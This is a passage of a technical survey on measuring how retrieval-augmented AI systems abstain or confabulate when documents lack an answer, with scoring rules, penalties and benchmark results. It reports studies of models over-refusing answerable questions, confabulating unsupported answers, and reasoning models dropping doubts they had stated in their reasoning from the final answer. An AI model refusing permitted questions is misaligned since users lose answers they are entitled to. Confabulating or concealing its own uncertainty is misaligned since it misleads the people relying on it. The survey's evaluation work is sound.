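The researcher now knows that about 56 of the 242 questions are actually covered. The system answers covered questions almost every time, so subtracting 56 from both the answers and the questions leaves 37 answers to 186 uncovered questions, which recovers the true rate of 20%.

The correction depends on accurate estimates of the judge's accuracy. With the 115 items, the error rate could be anywhere from 4% to 13%, so the corrected share of uncovered questions could be as high as 22% (at a 4% error rate) or as low as 15% (at 13%). *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the corrected estimate becomes unstable when the denominator is small. For a judge that is right 60% of the time on both groups, the denominator is 0.2, so an error of two percentage points in *p* becomes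 an error of ten points in *u*.

The worked example also assumes that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the system's, but a near-miss passage that misleads the judge may well mislead the system too. If the 14 uncovered questions that the judge wrongly labelled covered were all among the 40 confabulations, only 26 confabulations would remain in the uncovered group. The corrected rate would then be 14% instead of 20%, and the system would look safer than it is.

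## Scoring answers and abstentions together

Labels record which questions a system should have answered, but a test also needs a rule for turning responses into a score, and that rule can decide which system wins. A response can be right, wrong or an abstention, and the question can be covered or uncovered, so there are six basic outcomes:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
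| **Covered question** | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Over-abstention |
| **Uncovered question** | Answer from memory | Confabulation | Correct abstention |

Some responses don't fit neatly into any of these cells. In the Minecraft benchmark DeclineCraft, a model might reply that copper horse armour doesn't exist, even though the only evidence is that its documents don't mention it. Thakur and colleagues call this a premise denial and count it separately. Such denials made up 13.8% of responses to the unanswerable questions when models searched the wiki once. When the researchers counted them as abstentions instead, their findings about newer models and extended reasoning changed.

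Three rates describe how well a system abstains:

$$\text{abstention recall} = \frac{\text{correct abstentions}}{\text{uncovered questions}} \qquad \text{abstention precision} = \frac{\text{correct abstentions}}{\text{all abstentions}}$$

$$\text{over-abstention rate} = \frac{\text{over-abstentions}}{\text{covered questions}}$$

The names of these metrics vary between papers. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) uses "abstention accuracy" for abstention recall, and *Abstain-R1* (2026) uses "False-Unknown rate" for over-abstention. *ERA* combines abstention precision and recall into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is low if either one is low.

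### Two systems and a coverage share

Suppose the council is choosing between two benefits assistants. System A always answers, while System B often abstains:

| | A, covered | A, uncovered | B, covered | B, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 90% | 20% | 75% | 2% |
| Wrong | 10% | 80% | 5% | 8% |
| Abstains | 0% | 0% | 20% | 90% |

B has an abstention recall of 90% and an over-abstention rate of 20% whatever the mix of questions, but its abstention precision depends on the mix. With 800 covered and 200 uncovered questions, B abstains correctly 180 times and wrongly 160 times, so its precision is 53%. With 500 of each, it abstains correctly 450 times and wrongly 100 times, so its precision is 82%.

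Let *c* be the coverage share. Plain accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, is then

$$\text{A: } 0.90c + 0.20(1-c) = 0.20 + 0.70c \qquad \text{B: } 0.75c + 0.02(1-c) = 0.02 + 0.73c$$

A leads by 0.18 − 0.03*c*, which is positive for every possible coverage share. Plain accuracy would therefore favour A even if the documents covered almost nothing, because it scores a confabulation the same as an abstention. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) criticises mainstream benchmarks for this kind of grading, under which a guess can raise the score but not lower it.

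Now give each right answer +1, each wrong answer −1 and each abstention 0. *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (2025) uses this score under the name "effective reliability". The averages become

$$\text{A: } (0.90-0.10)c + (0.20-0.80)(1-c) = 1.40c - 0.60$$

$$\text{B: } (0.75-0.05)c + (0.02-0.08)(1-c) = 0.76c - 0.06$$

A and B score the same when 0.64*c* = 0.54, so B scores higher once the coverage share falls below about 84%. On 1,000 questions with 800 covered, A gets 760 right and 240 wrong, for 520 points. B gets 604 right and 56 wrong, for 548 points, because it has 156 fewer right answers than A but 184 fewer wrong ones.

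Whoever builds a test usually sets its coverage share, which may differ from the share among users' questions. If the council's documents cover 95% of residents' questions, a test with equal numbers of covered and uncovered questions would lead the council to choose the wrong product under this rule. Zero is a useful baseline because a program that abstains on every question scores zero. Product A scores below that when the coverage share is under 43%.

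### Choosing the penalty

Nothing requires a wrong answer to cost exactly one point. If it costs *k* points, B scores higher when

$$c < \frac{0.72k - 0.18}{0.67k - 0.03}$$

For penalties of 0.25 or less, A scores higher at any coverage share above zero. For penalties above 3, B always scores higher, even when the documents cover every question, because B also makes fewer mistakes on covered questions.

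The penalty *k* also sets how confident a system should be before it answers. An answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average, and abstaining earns zero, so answering is better when *p* is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1).

| Penalty *k* | Confidence needed to answer | B beats A when the coverage share is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | below 59% |
| 1 | 50% | below 84% |
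| 2 | 67% | below 96% |
| 4 | 80% | anything |

The council has to choose *k* by deciding how many right answers would make up for one wrong one. A resident who gets no answer can telephone, but one who is wrongly told that she doesn't qualify may never apply. This suggests a penalty well above 1 for eligibility questions, while questions about opening hours could have a lower one.

Do Rosario and colleagues used *k* = 4 in their test of commercial products, and then recalculated the scores with other penalties. (They count any answer to an uncovered question as wrong.)

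| Product | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 4 | *k* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.925 | 0.904 | 0.862 | 0.757 |
| Gemini | 0.916 | 0.875 | 0.793 | 0.588 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 0.840 | 0.815 | 0.767 | 0.645 |

The Gemini product abstained on only 0.2% of questions, and it drops from second place to last as the penalty rises. The researchers conclude that their findings don't depend on the choice of *k* = 4. That holds for first place, but the rest of the ranking depends heavily on the coverage share, which was 98.2% in this test. The published figures imply that at *k* = 4 Gemini would have fallen behind CustomGPT.ai if about 26 of the 1,000 questions had been uncovered instead of 18. With 200 uncovered questions and the same behaviour, Gemini would have scored about −0.08 and CustomGPT.ai about 0.50. These projections are rough because they estimate each product's behaviour on uncovered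 questions from only 18 of them.

None of the products was told about the penalty. Do Rosario and colleagues wanted to measure the products as customers receive them, which is the right choice for a buyer. But their design can't show whether a product abstains too little because it misjudges its own answers or because it wasn't told the penalty for a mistake. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes putting the confidence target in the instructions, and compares unstated penalties to an exam where students aren't told how much they lose for an error. With stated targets, evaluators can also test the same system at 50%, 80% and 90% confidence and check whether it adjusts.

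### Accuracy against answer rate

At a coverage share of 80%, A answers every question and is right 76% of the time. B answers 66% of the questions and is right on 92% of those. B may only be more cautious, rather than better at telling good answers from bad ones. A might do as well if it also declined to answer the third of questions it was least certain about.

To compare systems A and B, a researcher needs a confidence score for each answer. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has the model state a confidence *p* with its answer, and the system abstains if *p* is below a threshold *t*. As *t* rises from 0 to 1, the system answers fewer questions. Plotting accuracy on the answered questions against the answer rate gives a curve for each system, so the researcher can compare the two at the same answer rate. If A is right on 95% of the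 two-thirds of its answers with the highest confidence, it is the better system at that rate, but if it is right on only 80% of them, B is better.

Results in *ERA* show how steep the trade can be. One baseline asks Qwen3 8B, an open model, to judge whether its own answer is true, and uses the probability it gives to "True" as the confidence:

| Threshold | Right, of questions answered | Answered correctly, of answerable questions |
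|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93.1% | 20.9% |
| 0.7 | 97.3% | 13.3% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 1.4% |

A headline of "100% accurate when it answers" would be true of the last row, and the system would be almost useless.

A fixed penalty gives less information than the curve. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that a model trained with one penalty reaches only one point on the curve, so a different balance of accuracy and answer rate requires a different penalty. *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* reports the area under the accuracy–rejection curve, which plots the same tradeoff as accuracy against the share of questions declined. This area gives researchers a single number without choosing a threshold, but it includes answer rates that no council would accept. It also changes with the coverage share, because a test with more uncovered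 questions has more questions that every system should decline.

### The Trust-Score

Song and colleagues combine answers, abstentions and citations into one number, the Trust-Score. It uses their context-level rule, under which a question is answerable if the supplied documents support at least one claim in the reference answer.

The answer part gives credit only for claims that the documents contain. For a question *q*, let *G* be the claims in the reference answer, *D* the claims the documents support and *R* the claims in the response. Then

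$$AC_q = \frac{|G \cap D \cap R|}{|G \cap D|}$$

Suppose the reference answer has four claims and the documents support two of them. A model that gives only those two has a recall of 2/4 by the usual measure, while a model that adds a third from memory gets 3/4. Under the adjusted measure both get 2/2, so adding the claim from memory brings no advantage. Song and colleagues add up *AC* over the questions that are both answerable and answered. They divide this total by the number of questions answered to get precision, *P*<sub>AC</sub>, and by the number answerable to get recall, *R*<sub>AC</sub>. F1<sub>AC</sub> is the harmonic mean of the two.

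The refusal part ignores whether answers are right and looks only at the decision to answer. F1<sub>ref</sub> combines abstention precision and recall as defined above. F1<sub>ans</sub> does the same for answering: its precision is the share of answered questions that were answerable, and its recall is the share of answerable questions that the model answered. The refusal score is their mean:

$$F1_{GR} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(F1_{ref} + F1_{ans}\right)$$

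For the citation part, F1<sub>GC</sub>, software checks whether the documents cited for each statement support it when taken together, which gives the recall. A citation loses precision only if its document doesn't support the statement and the other citations are enough without it. Both averages cover only the questions the model answered. The final score is

$$\text{Trust-Score} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(F1_{AC} + F1_{GR} + F1_{GC}\right)$$

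Consider what a system that never abstains gets for F1<sub>GR</sub>. It makes no correct abstentions, so F1<sub>ref</sub> is 0. It answers every answerable question, so its recall for answering is 1, and its precision is simply the answerable share *c*. That gives

$$F1_{ans} = \frac{2 \cdot c \cdot 1}{c + 1} \qquad\text{and so}\qquad F1_{GR} = \frac{c}{1+c}$$

On ASQA, where 610 of 948 questions are answerable, this is 610/1,558, or 39.15 on a scale of 100. By the same reasoning, a system that always abstains gets (1 − *c*)/(2 − *c*). The table adds System B, with the behaviour it had in the council example:

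| F1<sub>GR</sub> | ASQA (610 of 948 answerable) | QAMPARI (295 of 1,000) | ELI5 (207 of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never abstains | 39.15 | 22.78 | 17.15 |
| Always abstains | 26.28 | 41.35 | 44.23 |
| System B | 82.9 | 84.6 | 82.7 |

These exact values appear in the published results. FRONT, an earlier method for training models to cite their sources, answered every question on all three sets when built on Llama 2 7B, and scored 39.15, 22.78 and 17.15. It did not judge answerability on either ASQA or ELI5, so its lower score on ELI5 does not mean it judged answerability worse there.

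System B's score barely changes, because its two kinds of error happen to offset each other as the mix of questions changes. The gap between B and a system that never abstains still grows from 44 points on ASQA to 66 on ELI5, though both systems behave the same on each dataset. F1<sub>GR</sub> is therefore suitable for comparing systems on one fixed set of questions, but not for comparing results across datasets with different coverage shares. The same limit applies when two papers use one dataset with different retrievers, because the retriever changes which questions are answerable.

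Averaging the three parts of Trust-Score can also hide a complete failure to abstain. On ASQA, the version of FRONT that answered every question had a Trust-Score of 56.16, partly because its citations scored 68.86.

Scoring answerable and unanswerable questions separately keeps the results from depending on the mix of the two. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* reports "Dual Accuracy", which consists of two separate scores, accuracy on answerable questions and abstention recall on unanswerable ones. *GRACE* (2026) reports balanced accuracy, which gives the two kinds of question equal weight, alongside plain accuracy, which is meant to reflect real use. Plain accuracy reflects real use only if users' questions have the same mix as the test, which had 1,200 answerable and 251 unanswerable questions in one dataset and 296 and 204 in the other.

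Even a balanced score can mislead without a baseline. DeclineCraft's balanced F1 is the F1 for deciding to answer, calculated as if answerable and unanswerable questions were equally common. A program that always answers would score 67. Qwen3-Next, an open model that abstained correctly on only 13% of the unanswerable questions, scored 69, just two points higher.

### Separating retrieval from the decision to answer

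After a retrieval miss, a model that abstains has behaved well, but the resident still leaves without an answer. von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026), in *The RAT*, keep both facts in view with a statistical model of three yes-or-no variables. *R* is 1 if retrieval succeeded, *A* is 1 if the language model abstained, and *T* is 1 if the final answer was right, which they call task success. The model follows the order of events in a RAG system. Retrieval succeeds or fails, the chance of abstaining depends on that result, and the chance of a right answer depends on both. Multiplying the three chances gives the probability of any combination of outcomes, so five probabilities are enough to describe a system:

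- *r*, the chance that retrieval succeeds
- *a₀* and *a₁*, the chances of abstaining after failed and successful retrieval
- *t₀* and *t₁*, the chances that an answer is right after failed and successful retrieval

A fourth variable, *G*, is 1 when the language model does what its designers want, which is to abstain after failed retrieval or answer correctly after successful retrieval. The researchers call this policy adherence:

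$$P(G=1) = (1-r)\,a_0 + r\,(1-a_1)\,t_1$$

The approach is Bayesian. It starts by treating every value of each probability as equally likely, then updates on the labelled responses. This gives a range of plausible values for each probability and for anything calculated from them. The approach still works when some responses lack a label.

Von Däniken and colleagues applied it to 27 combinations of three retrievers, three fairly small open models and three datasets, with 10,000 questions from each dataset. These are the estimates for Natural Questions with a retriever that searches by meaning, which succeeded on 34.7% of the questions:

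| | Apertus 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains after failed retrieval (*a₀*) | 3.9% | 38.2% | 51.3% |
| Abstains after successful retrieval (*a₁*) | 0.7% | 2.1% | 6.0% |
| Answer right after failed retrieval (*t₀*) | 16.1% | 19.2% | 25.6% |
| Answer right after successful retrieval (*t₁*) | 40.2% | 48.5% | 49.4% |
| Task success | 23.9% | 24.2% | 24.3% |
| Policy adherence | 16.4% | 41.4% | 49.6% |

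The three models give almost the same share of right answers, but Apertus reaches it partly by answering nearly every question after retrieval fails. About 10 of its 24 percentage points of accuracy come from these unsupported answers, compared with 8 for Qwen. The models differ more in their wrong answers, which plain accuracy doesn't count. Across all 27 combinations, models abstained 3% to 57% of the time after failed retrieval, but never more than 8% after successful retrieval.

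However, policy adherence shouldn't be used alone to rank systems. A program that always abstains would score 65% in this example and 85% on HotpotQA with the same retriever, because it adheres to the policy whenever retrieval fails. Qwen, the best of the three models, scored 50% and 57%. A worse retriever can also raise the score. On both Natural Questions and HotpotQA, Qwen's adherence was highest with the retriever that succeeded least often, because abstaining after a failure is easier than answering correctly after a success. The five separate probabilities are more informative than the total.

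The labels also call for some caution. Retrieval counted as successful only if all the gold passages were among the five supplied, but Kochergin and Konovalov found that passages not marked as gold can contain the answer. Some answers that look unsupported may therefore have had good evidence. Answers to Natural Questions and HotpotQA also had to match the reference exactly, including capitalization, so strict marking partly explains the low accuracy after successful retrieval. The knowledge base contained the relevant documents for every question, so all the failures were retrieval misses. Every abstention that counts towards the model's policy adherence is therefore an over-abstention by the system as a whole.

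In HotpotQA, every question has two gold passages, and retrieval often finds just one. Von Däniken and colleagues therefore also ran a ternary version, in which retrieval can fail, partly succeed or succeed. With a retriever that combines searching by words and by meaning, 56% of the questions fell in the middle group:

| Qwen3.5 9B on HotpotQA | No gold passage | One of two | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
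| Abstains | 72.3% | 35.8% | 3.6% |
| Right when it answers | 24.2% | 49.3% | 67.9% |

In the two-way version, Qwen abstained on 46% of questions after failed retrieval, which suggested that it often missed the lack of evidence. The rate was low largely because it included questions with one of the two gold passages, where answering is more defensible. With no gold passage, Qwen abstained on nearly three-quarters of questions. The ternary version doesn't establish what a model should do with one passage, since the dataset doesn't record whether that passage alone was enough. It also gives no credit for a reply that answers the supported part and states what is missing.

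The model can help decide how to spend a small labelling budget. Suppose the council has 100 fully labelled responses and can afford more labels, and software already detects abstentions. To estimate policy adherence, the council should check retrieval before answers. Three of the four combinations of retrieval success and abstention determine the outcome, so an answer needs marking only if retrieval succeeded and the system didn't abstain. For Qwen on HotpotQA, a retrieval label supplied 66% of the information that a full label would, compared with 29% for an answer label. To estimate task success, the council should mark answers instead.

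Labels from a judge model improved precision only slightly. Adding 5,000 responses labelled by GPT-4o mini to 200 labelled by hand narrowed the 95% interval for Apertus's policy adherence on HotpotQA only from 9.4 to 8.0 percentage points. GPT-4o mini misclassified 17% to 19% of failed retrievals as successful, and a more accurate judge would narrow the interval further.

### Should a right answer from memory count?

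Suppose the documents don't mention the longest Apollo mission and a system answers, correctly, Apollo 17. Plain accuracy awards one point, while the rule from Do Rosario and colleagues subtracts four. *ERA* counts the question as answerable if the model reliably gets it right without documents, in which case abstaining would be the error. The Trust-Score gives no credit for the answer, lowers *P*<sub>AC</sub> because the model answered one more question, and counts a missed abstention.

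The credit given to answers from memory can change which system scores higher. With a penalty of 1, System B outscores System A when the coverage share is below 84% if answers from memory earn a point, below 88% if they earn nothing, and below 90% if they lose a point. In the product test, giving full credit for right answers to uncovered questions would cut OpenAI's lead over Gemini at *k* = 4 from 0.069 to about 0.024.

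One argument for giving credit is that the user got a true answer, so scoring it the same as an invented benefit rule overstates the harm. Strict scoring is also more sensitive to labelling errors, because it penalises good answers to covered questions that the judge model has mislabelled as uncovered.

The argument against this credit is that it may reward knowledge the organisation won't benefit from. A model's general knowledge of Apollo missions can help it on a test of public facts, but not with a council's local grant rules. Two RAG products with identical search and instructions would then get different scores because one uses a model trained on more text. A right answer also doesn't prove that the model had learned the fact. Thakur and colleagues asked models the unanswerable DeclineCraft questions without any documents. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 19.8%, the highest of any model,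 although its training data ended before the relevant pages existed. The researchers think it guessed from older game rules.

For a product whose users are promised answers only from its documents, the case against crediting answers from memory seems stronger, and they should earn nothing. Whether they should also lose points depends on how serious it is to break that promise, but the report should count them separately from confabulations so that readers can apply their own rule. For a general assistant, a remembered answer can deserve credit if the system tells the user that it didn't come from the documents. *GRACE* partly follows this approach by marking a correct guess as wrong when the response doesn't warn that the evidence is insufficient.

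### What to publish with a score

The most useful figures a report can publish are the counts for each of the six outcomes. From these, a reader can calculate every rate in this section except the citation and claim scores, apply a different penalty, and reweight the results for a different coverage share. For example, the council could use counts from a test with equal numbers of covered and uncovered questions to estimate how the system would perform with documents that cover 90% of what residents ask, which it couldn't do from a Trust-Score or an overall accuracy.

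The counts mean little without the rule for labelling questions as covered. A report should specify whether "covered" refers to the whole knowledge base or to the supplied context, who or what assigned the labels, and how often they were wrong in a hand-checked sample. It should also compare the systems tested with always answering and always abstaining. If a system produces confidence scores, it is better to report results across all confidence thresholds than at just one.

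Evaluations should also report how they handle unusual responses, such as premise denials, partial answers and technical failures. In DeclineCraft, 1.9% of responses ran out of space before reaching an answer. DeclineCraft excluded them from the abstention and attempt rates but gave them zero for accuracy. This choice is reasonable, and reporting it lets readers judge it for themselves.

Finally, the report should print the exact instructions each system received. After their product test, Do Rosario and colleagues found in their logs that the OpenAI and Gemini products had been told to decline when the documents lacked an answer. Their own employer's product had not been told to do so, yet it abstained the most. Without that disclosure, readers comparing the abstention rates would have assumed that all three products had the same instructions.

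## Why models confabulate or abstain when evidence is missing

When the knowledge base covers a question, a correct answer reveals little about how the system produced it. Suppose a page in a council's knowledge base gives the state pension age, which the model also learned in training. The model will give the same answer whether or not it uses the page. If the council deletes the page, a model that relied on it should abstain, while one that relied on memory will answer as before.

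The three commercial products that Do Rosario and colleagues tested were almost equally accurate when they answered, at 97.0% to 98.0%, but they differed on questions the documents didn't cover. Two usually abstained on those questions, while the Gemini product answered nearly every time. Memory alone cannot explain the high accuracy, because GPT-5.4 without documents answered only 28.6% of the questions correctly. The Gemini product apparently used the documents when they contained the answer and relied on memory when they didn't, a pattern that tests on covered questions alone could not have revealed.

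Researchers have proposed several reasons why models confabulate when evidence is missing. Retrieved passages on the right subject may raise a model's confidence even if they lack the answer, training may have rewarded guessing, or the instructions may not rule out guessing.

### Abstention with and without retrieved text

Joren and colleagues compared how often models from 2024 abstained with and without retrieved passages. Those rates are out of date, but the comparison is still the usual starting point.

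| Model | Abstains without passages | Abstains with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

They suggest that any contextual information may make a model more confident, so that it answers when it should abstain.

The fall in abstention alone doesn't prove this, because some of the passages contained the answer, and a model should abstain less when it has the answer. Gemini's 100% abstention rate also looks like an effect of the prompt, since a model that declines every question probably isn't assessing whether it can answer each one.

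Sorting the responses by whether the context was sufficient gives better evidence. With sufficient context, the models were right more often, but when they failed, they usually gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. With insufficient context, they abstained more and confabulated more. Claude abstained more than GPT-4o and Gemini in these cases and got fewer questions right. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model, confabulated far more than the others except on HotpotQA, where the contexts were shorter.

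The leading models were still right on 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context. Joren and colleagues list eight reasons:

| Reason | Example or explanation |
|---|---|
| Yes-or-no question | "Is there a total eclipse in the United States this year?" A guess is right half the time. |
| Few possible answers | Which of two named bands has more members? |
| The model infers a missing link | The context describes a video game called *Mickey's Safari in Letterland* and names the voice of Mickey Mouse, but doesn't connect the game to the Mickey Mouse series. |
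| The model remembers a missing fact | The context lists a film's actresses but not the television role that the question asks about. |
| Long chain of reasoning | Counting the cyclists who won three races in one year means cross-referencing several lists. |
| Ambiguous question | The question asks for the spouse of "a cast member", and the model guesses which one. |
| Labelling error | The judge model mislabelled the context or the answer. |
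| The model already knew the answer | It also answers correctly without any context. |

Some of these cases are labelling errors by the judge model rather than failures to abstain. If the context contains all the lists of cyclists, a patient reader could work out the answer from them, so the context is arguably sufficient.

Joren and colleagues believe that the last reason, memory of the whole answer, explains most of the 35% to 62%, but they also found many correct answers after excluding questions that a model could answer without context. Both can be true if memory often supplies one step of an answer. Such an answer would worry a benefits office more than a wholly invented one, because most of it would match the council's pages and only one step would have no source.

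### Well-known documents and obscure ones

If memory fills the gaps, correct answers without full evidence should be more common for well-known documents. Jonah, Akinseloyin and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG*, tested this with four models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick. The prompt told each model to answer only from the three retrieved chunks or abstain. The researchers then separated the questions by whether retrieval had found every gold source:

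| Question set | Right with all gold sources | Right with some or all missing |
|---|---|---|
| PubLayNet: facts from one scientific page | 56.5% | 0% |
| SPIQA: facts from several computer science papers | 84.7% | 58.4% |
| HotpotQA: one article leads to the next | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| HotpotQA: comparing two named things | 95.3% | 71.4% |

They attribute the difference to how widely the documents have circulated, though they allow that partial clues in the context may also help.

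The zero on PubLayNet is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on only 12 answers. The published rates imply that retrieval missed the page for just three of the 30 questions. Those questions also had a single source, so a miss left the model with nothing from the right page. A HotpotQA question has two gold sources, and a model given one of them may need to supply only what the other contains. Comparison questions also often have only two possible answers, so 71.4% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

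Another of the tests is more convincing. In both collections, it used questions whose answers appeared only in figures or tables, and it gave the models only the text. On PubLayNet, none of the four models answered any of the 35 questions correctly. On SPIQA, whose papers are better known, each answered two or three of 26. The gap between well-known and obscure documents shrinks to about ten percentage points in this test. Also, two-thirds of the PubLayNet answers were values from table cells, which are very hard to guess.

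An organisation with private documents should therefore expect fewer lucky answers than these public collections suggest, but not fewer attempts, since a model may be unable to detect when a question falls outside what it learned in training.

### Which flaws models notice

Muhamed and colleagues tested more than 30 models, the newest from 2025, by altering answerable questions and their contexts. They started with 100 questions that all the leading models in the study answered correctly, so that any later failure would come from the alteration. Their catalogue has 176 kinds of change, grouped into six types of flaw: ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, a false premise, the wrong level of detail, and a request for opinion or prediction where the context has only facts.

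In one example of ambiguity, the original question asks when the East India Company took control of India. The altered version asks about "the company", and the context now also mentions the Dutch East India Company.

Each flaw can be slight, moderate or severe. A model should answer when the flaw is slight and refuse when it is moderate or severe. Four models wrote the altered examples, and only those approved by all four were kept. A human expert accepted 93.1% of a sample from the single-document set and 88.3% of a sample from the multi-document set.

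Claude Sonnet 4 had the best refusal accuracy with one document, 73.0%, but fell to 36.1% with several. DeepSeek-R1 had the best multi-document accuracy, 47.4%. A refusal counted as correct only if the model also gave the right reason, so a refusal accuracy below 50% doesn't mean that a model answered more than half of the flawed questions. GPT-4o, for example, failed to refuse in only 4.3% of the single-document cases that called for it, but named the right flaw 54.1% of the time. It also refused more than 60% of the answerable questions.

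The headline result also understates how well models handle uncovered questions. Every model handled missing information better than any other flaw, and found it nearly impossible to handle questions that asked for the wrong level of detail. Models often gave "missing information" as the reason whatever the real flaw was. A resident who asks for the average grant in her ward, when the documents list two individual payments, may get a worse response than one who asks about a rule the documents omit.

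The models that less often answered when they should have refused tended to refuse more answerable questions, with a correlation of −0.78 between the two errors. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) similarly found that Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on 37.0% of answerable questions in English and 14.8% in Japanese, while GPT-5 averaged 6.5% across the two languages. Claude also caught every contradiction in that benchmark, where many models relied on one source and ignored the other.

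### Whether longer reasoning helps

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models are worse at recognizing questions they cannot answer, even though writing out intermediate steps should give them a chance to notice a gap. The benchmark combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Only some of the datasets, such as SQuAD 2.0 and Musique, resemble RAG. Others contain questions about the unknown future or questions that rest on a false premise.

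One study compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced abstention on unanswerable questions by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics, which such training emphasises. When the researchers deleted everything in a word problem except its final question, the reasoning models often invented the missing numbers. Giving one model up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning instead of 512 improved its accuracy but left abstention unchanged or made it worse.

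The written reasoning often expressed doubt, but the final answer left it out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, a 2025 paper on reasoning models, similarly concludes that these models recognize internally that a problem has no solution but don't abstain.

These were early reasoning models, and their abstentions were scored by a small judge model that agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Later results don't favor reasoning either. Muhamed and colleagues found that letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer raised its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tested models on instructions for robots, found that GPT-5.4 abstained less as its reasoning effort rose. Robot instructions are very different from document search, but the models abstained most often in a comparable case, when the object named in the instruction was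 missing (41.3% of the time).

Model size has a less consistent effect. Kirichenko and colleagues found almost no difference between Llama models of 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, and *The Yes-Man Syndrome* found little between the three sizes of GPT-5.4. Muhamed and colleagues also conclude that scale doesn't help, but their figures are more mixed. Refusal accuracy roughly tripled between the small and large Llama models they tested and rose from 5.1% to 19.3% between the small and large OLMo 2 models, though the larger models in both families still did badly.

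### Models released in 2026

The newest results come mostly from tests outside RAG. *EarthRecord* (2026) gave agents questions about satellite images and let them reply that the evidence was insufficient. That was the right response to 12 of the questions, each of which the agents attempted three times. The table compares those 36 runs with the runs on answerable questions about recognising something in the images:

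| Model | Abstained when evidence was insufficient | Abstained on answerable recognition questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 of 36 | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 35 of 36 | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 5.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 36 of 36 | 29.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 of 36 | 38.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 36 of 36 | 42.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 of 36 | 0.0% |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol nearly always abstained when they should have and seldom abstained when they shouldn't have, so the trade-off in the 2025 results is avoidable. Three of the GPT models achieved perfect scores but also declined many answerable questions. For example, GPT-6.1 Terra declined 28 recognition questions on all three attempts, while Opus 5.5 answered 15 of them correctly every time. Twelve insufficient-evidence questions are too few to rank the leading models.

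Gemini 3 Flash's results show why abstention shouldn't be treated as a fixed trait of a model. It abstained in 14% of these runs and in 2% of the uncovered trials in the commercial product test, but on 71% of the unanswerable Minecraft questions in DeclineCraft. The tests differed in their questions, instructions and the software around the model.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight recent models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science and allowed them to abstain. When the researchers replaced the right option with another wrong one, abstention rose by only 5 percentage points on average. Abstention varied far more between models. With the right answer present, it ranged from 0.0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63.0% for ChatGPT Astra. Most of the abstention therefore had little to do with whether a right answer was available. However, the test supplied options instead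 of documents, so a model could notice that the right answer was missing only if it knew the subject.

### Abstaining despite knowing the answer

Fasolino's *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with a prompt to answer only from the context and otherwise reply "Not enough information". The model abstained in all 147 runs when given three true but off-topic passages. When it was given no context and told to use its own knowledge, it answered correctly in 83.7% of runs.

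Ordinary retrieval also made the model fail on some questions that it answered correctly without passages. Accuracy was 77.6% with retrieved passages, about six points lower than with none. When asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, the model correctly named the San Francisco 49ers without passages but replied "Not enough information" with them.

This is a failure for a general assistant, but the council's assistant should answer only from the documents, so the 147 abstentions are right for it. The lost answers are a reason to repair the retriever. The experiment used 37 distinct questions about famous subjects and one compressed model, so the perfect score shouldn't be read as a general rate.

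*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* tested three small models on harder passages. The prompt told the models to abstain if information was missing, and they answered at most 3% of the time when the retriever's best-matching passages contained no answer. The researcher then took a passage that contained the answer and replaced it with a false one, such as another singer's name. With this change, the models answered 41.6% of the time, and 63% of those answers repeated the false one.

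In the second result, the altered passage appears to answer the question, so a system told to trust its documents could reasonably repeat it. That is not really a failure to notice missing evidence. The first result is more surprising, because near-miss passages did so little harm. The format may have helped, since every response had to begin by choosing "answer" or "abstain", and few deployed systems provide such a reminder.

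### The commit-abstain circuit

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked inside ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters for what determines whether they answer or abstain. They used SQuAD 2.0, Musique questions with a supporting document removed, and a set of questions with no known answer.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing from scores that it gives to every possible next token. Nguyen and colleagues listed the tokens that begin an abstention, such as the first token of "Don't know". They then measured the model's leaning before it had written anything:

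$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t \in \mathcal{C}} z_t(x) - \max_{t \in \mathcal{A}} z_t(x)$$

Here *z_t(x)* is the score of token *t* for the question and context *x*, *𝒜* is the set of abstaining tokens, and *𝒞* is the set of all other tokens. A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. If the best answering token scores 14 and the best abstaining token scores 11, the margin is 3. The sign of the margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

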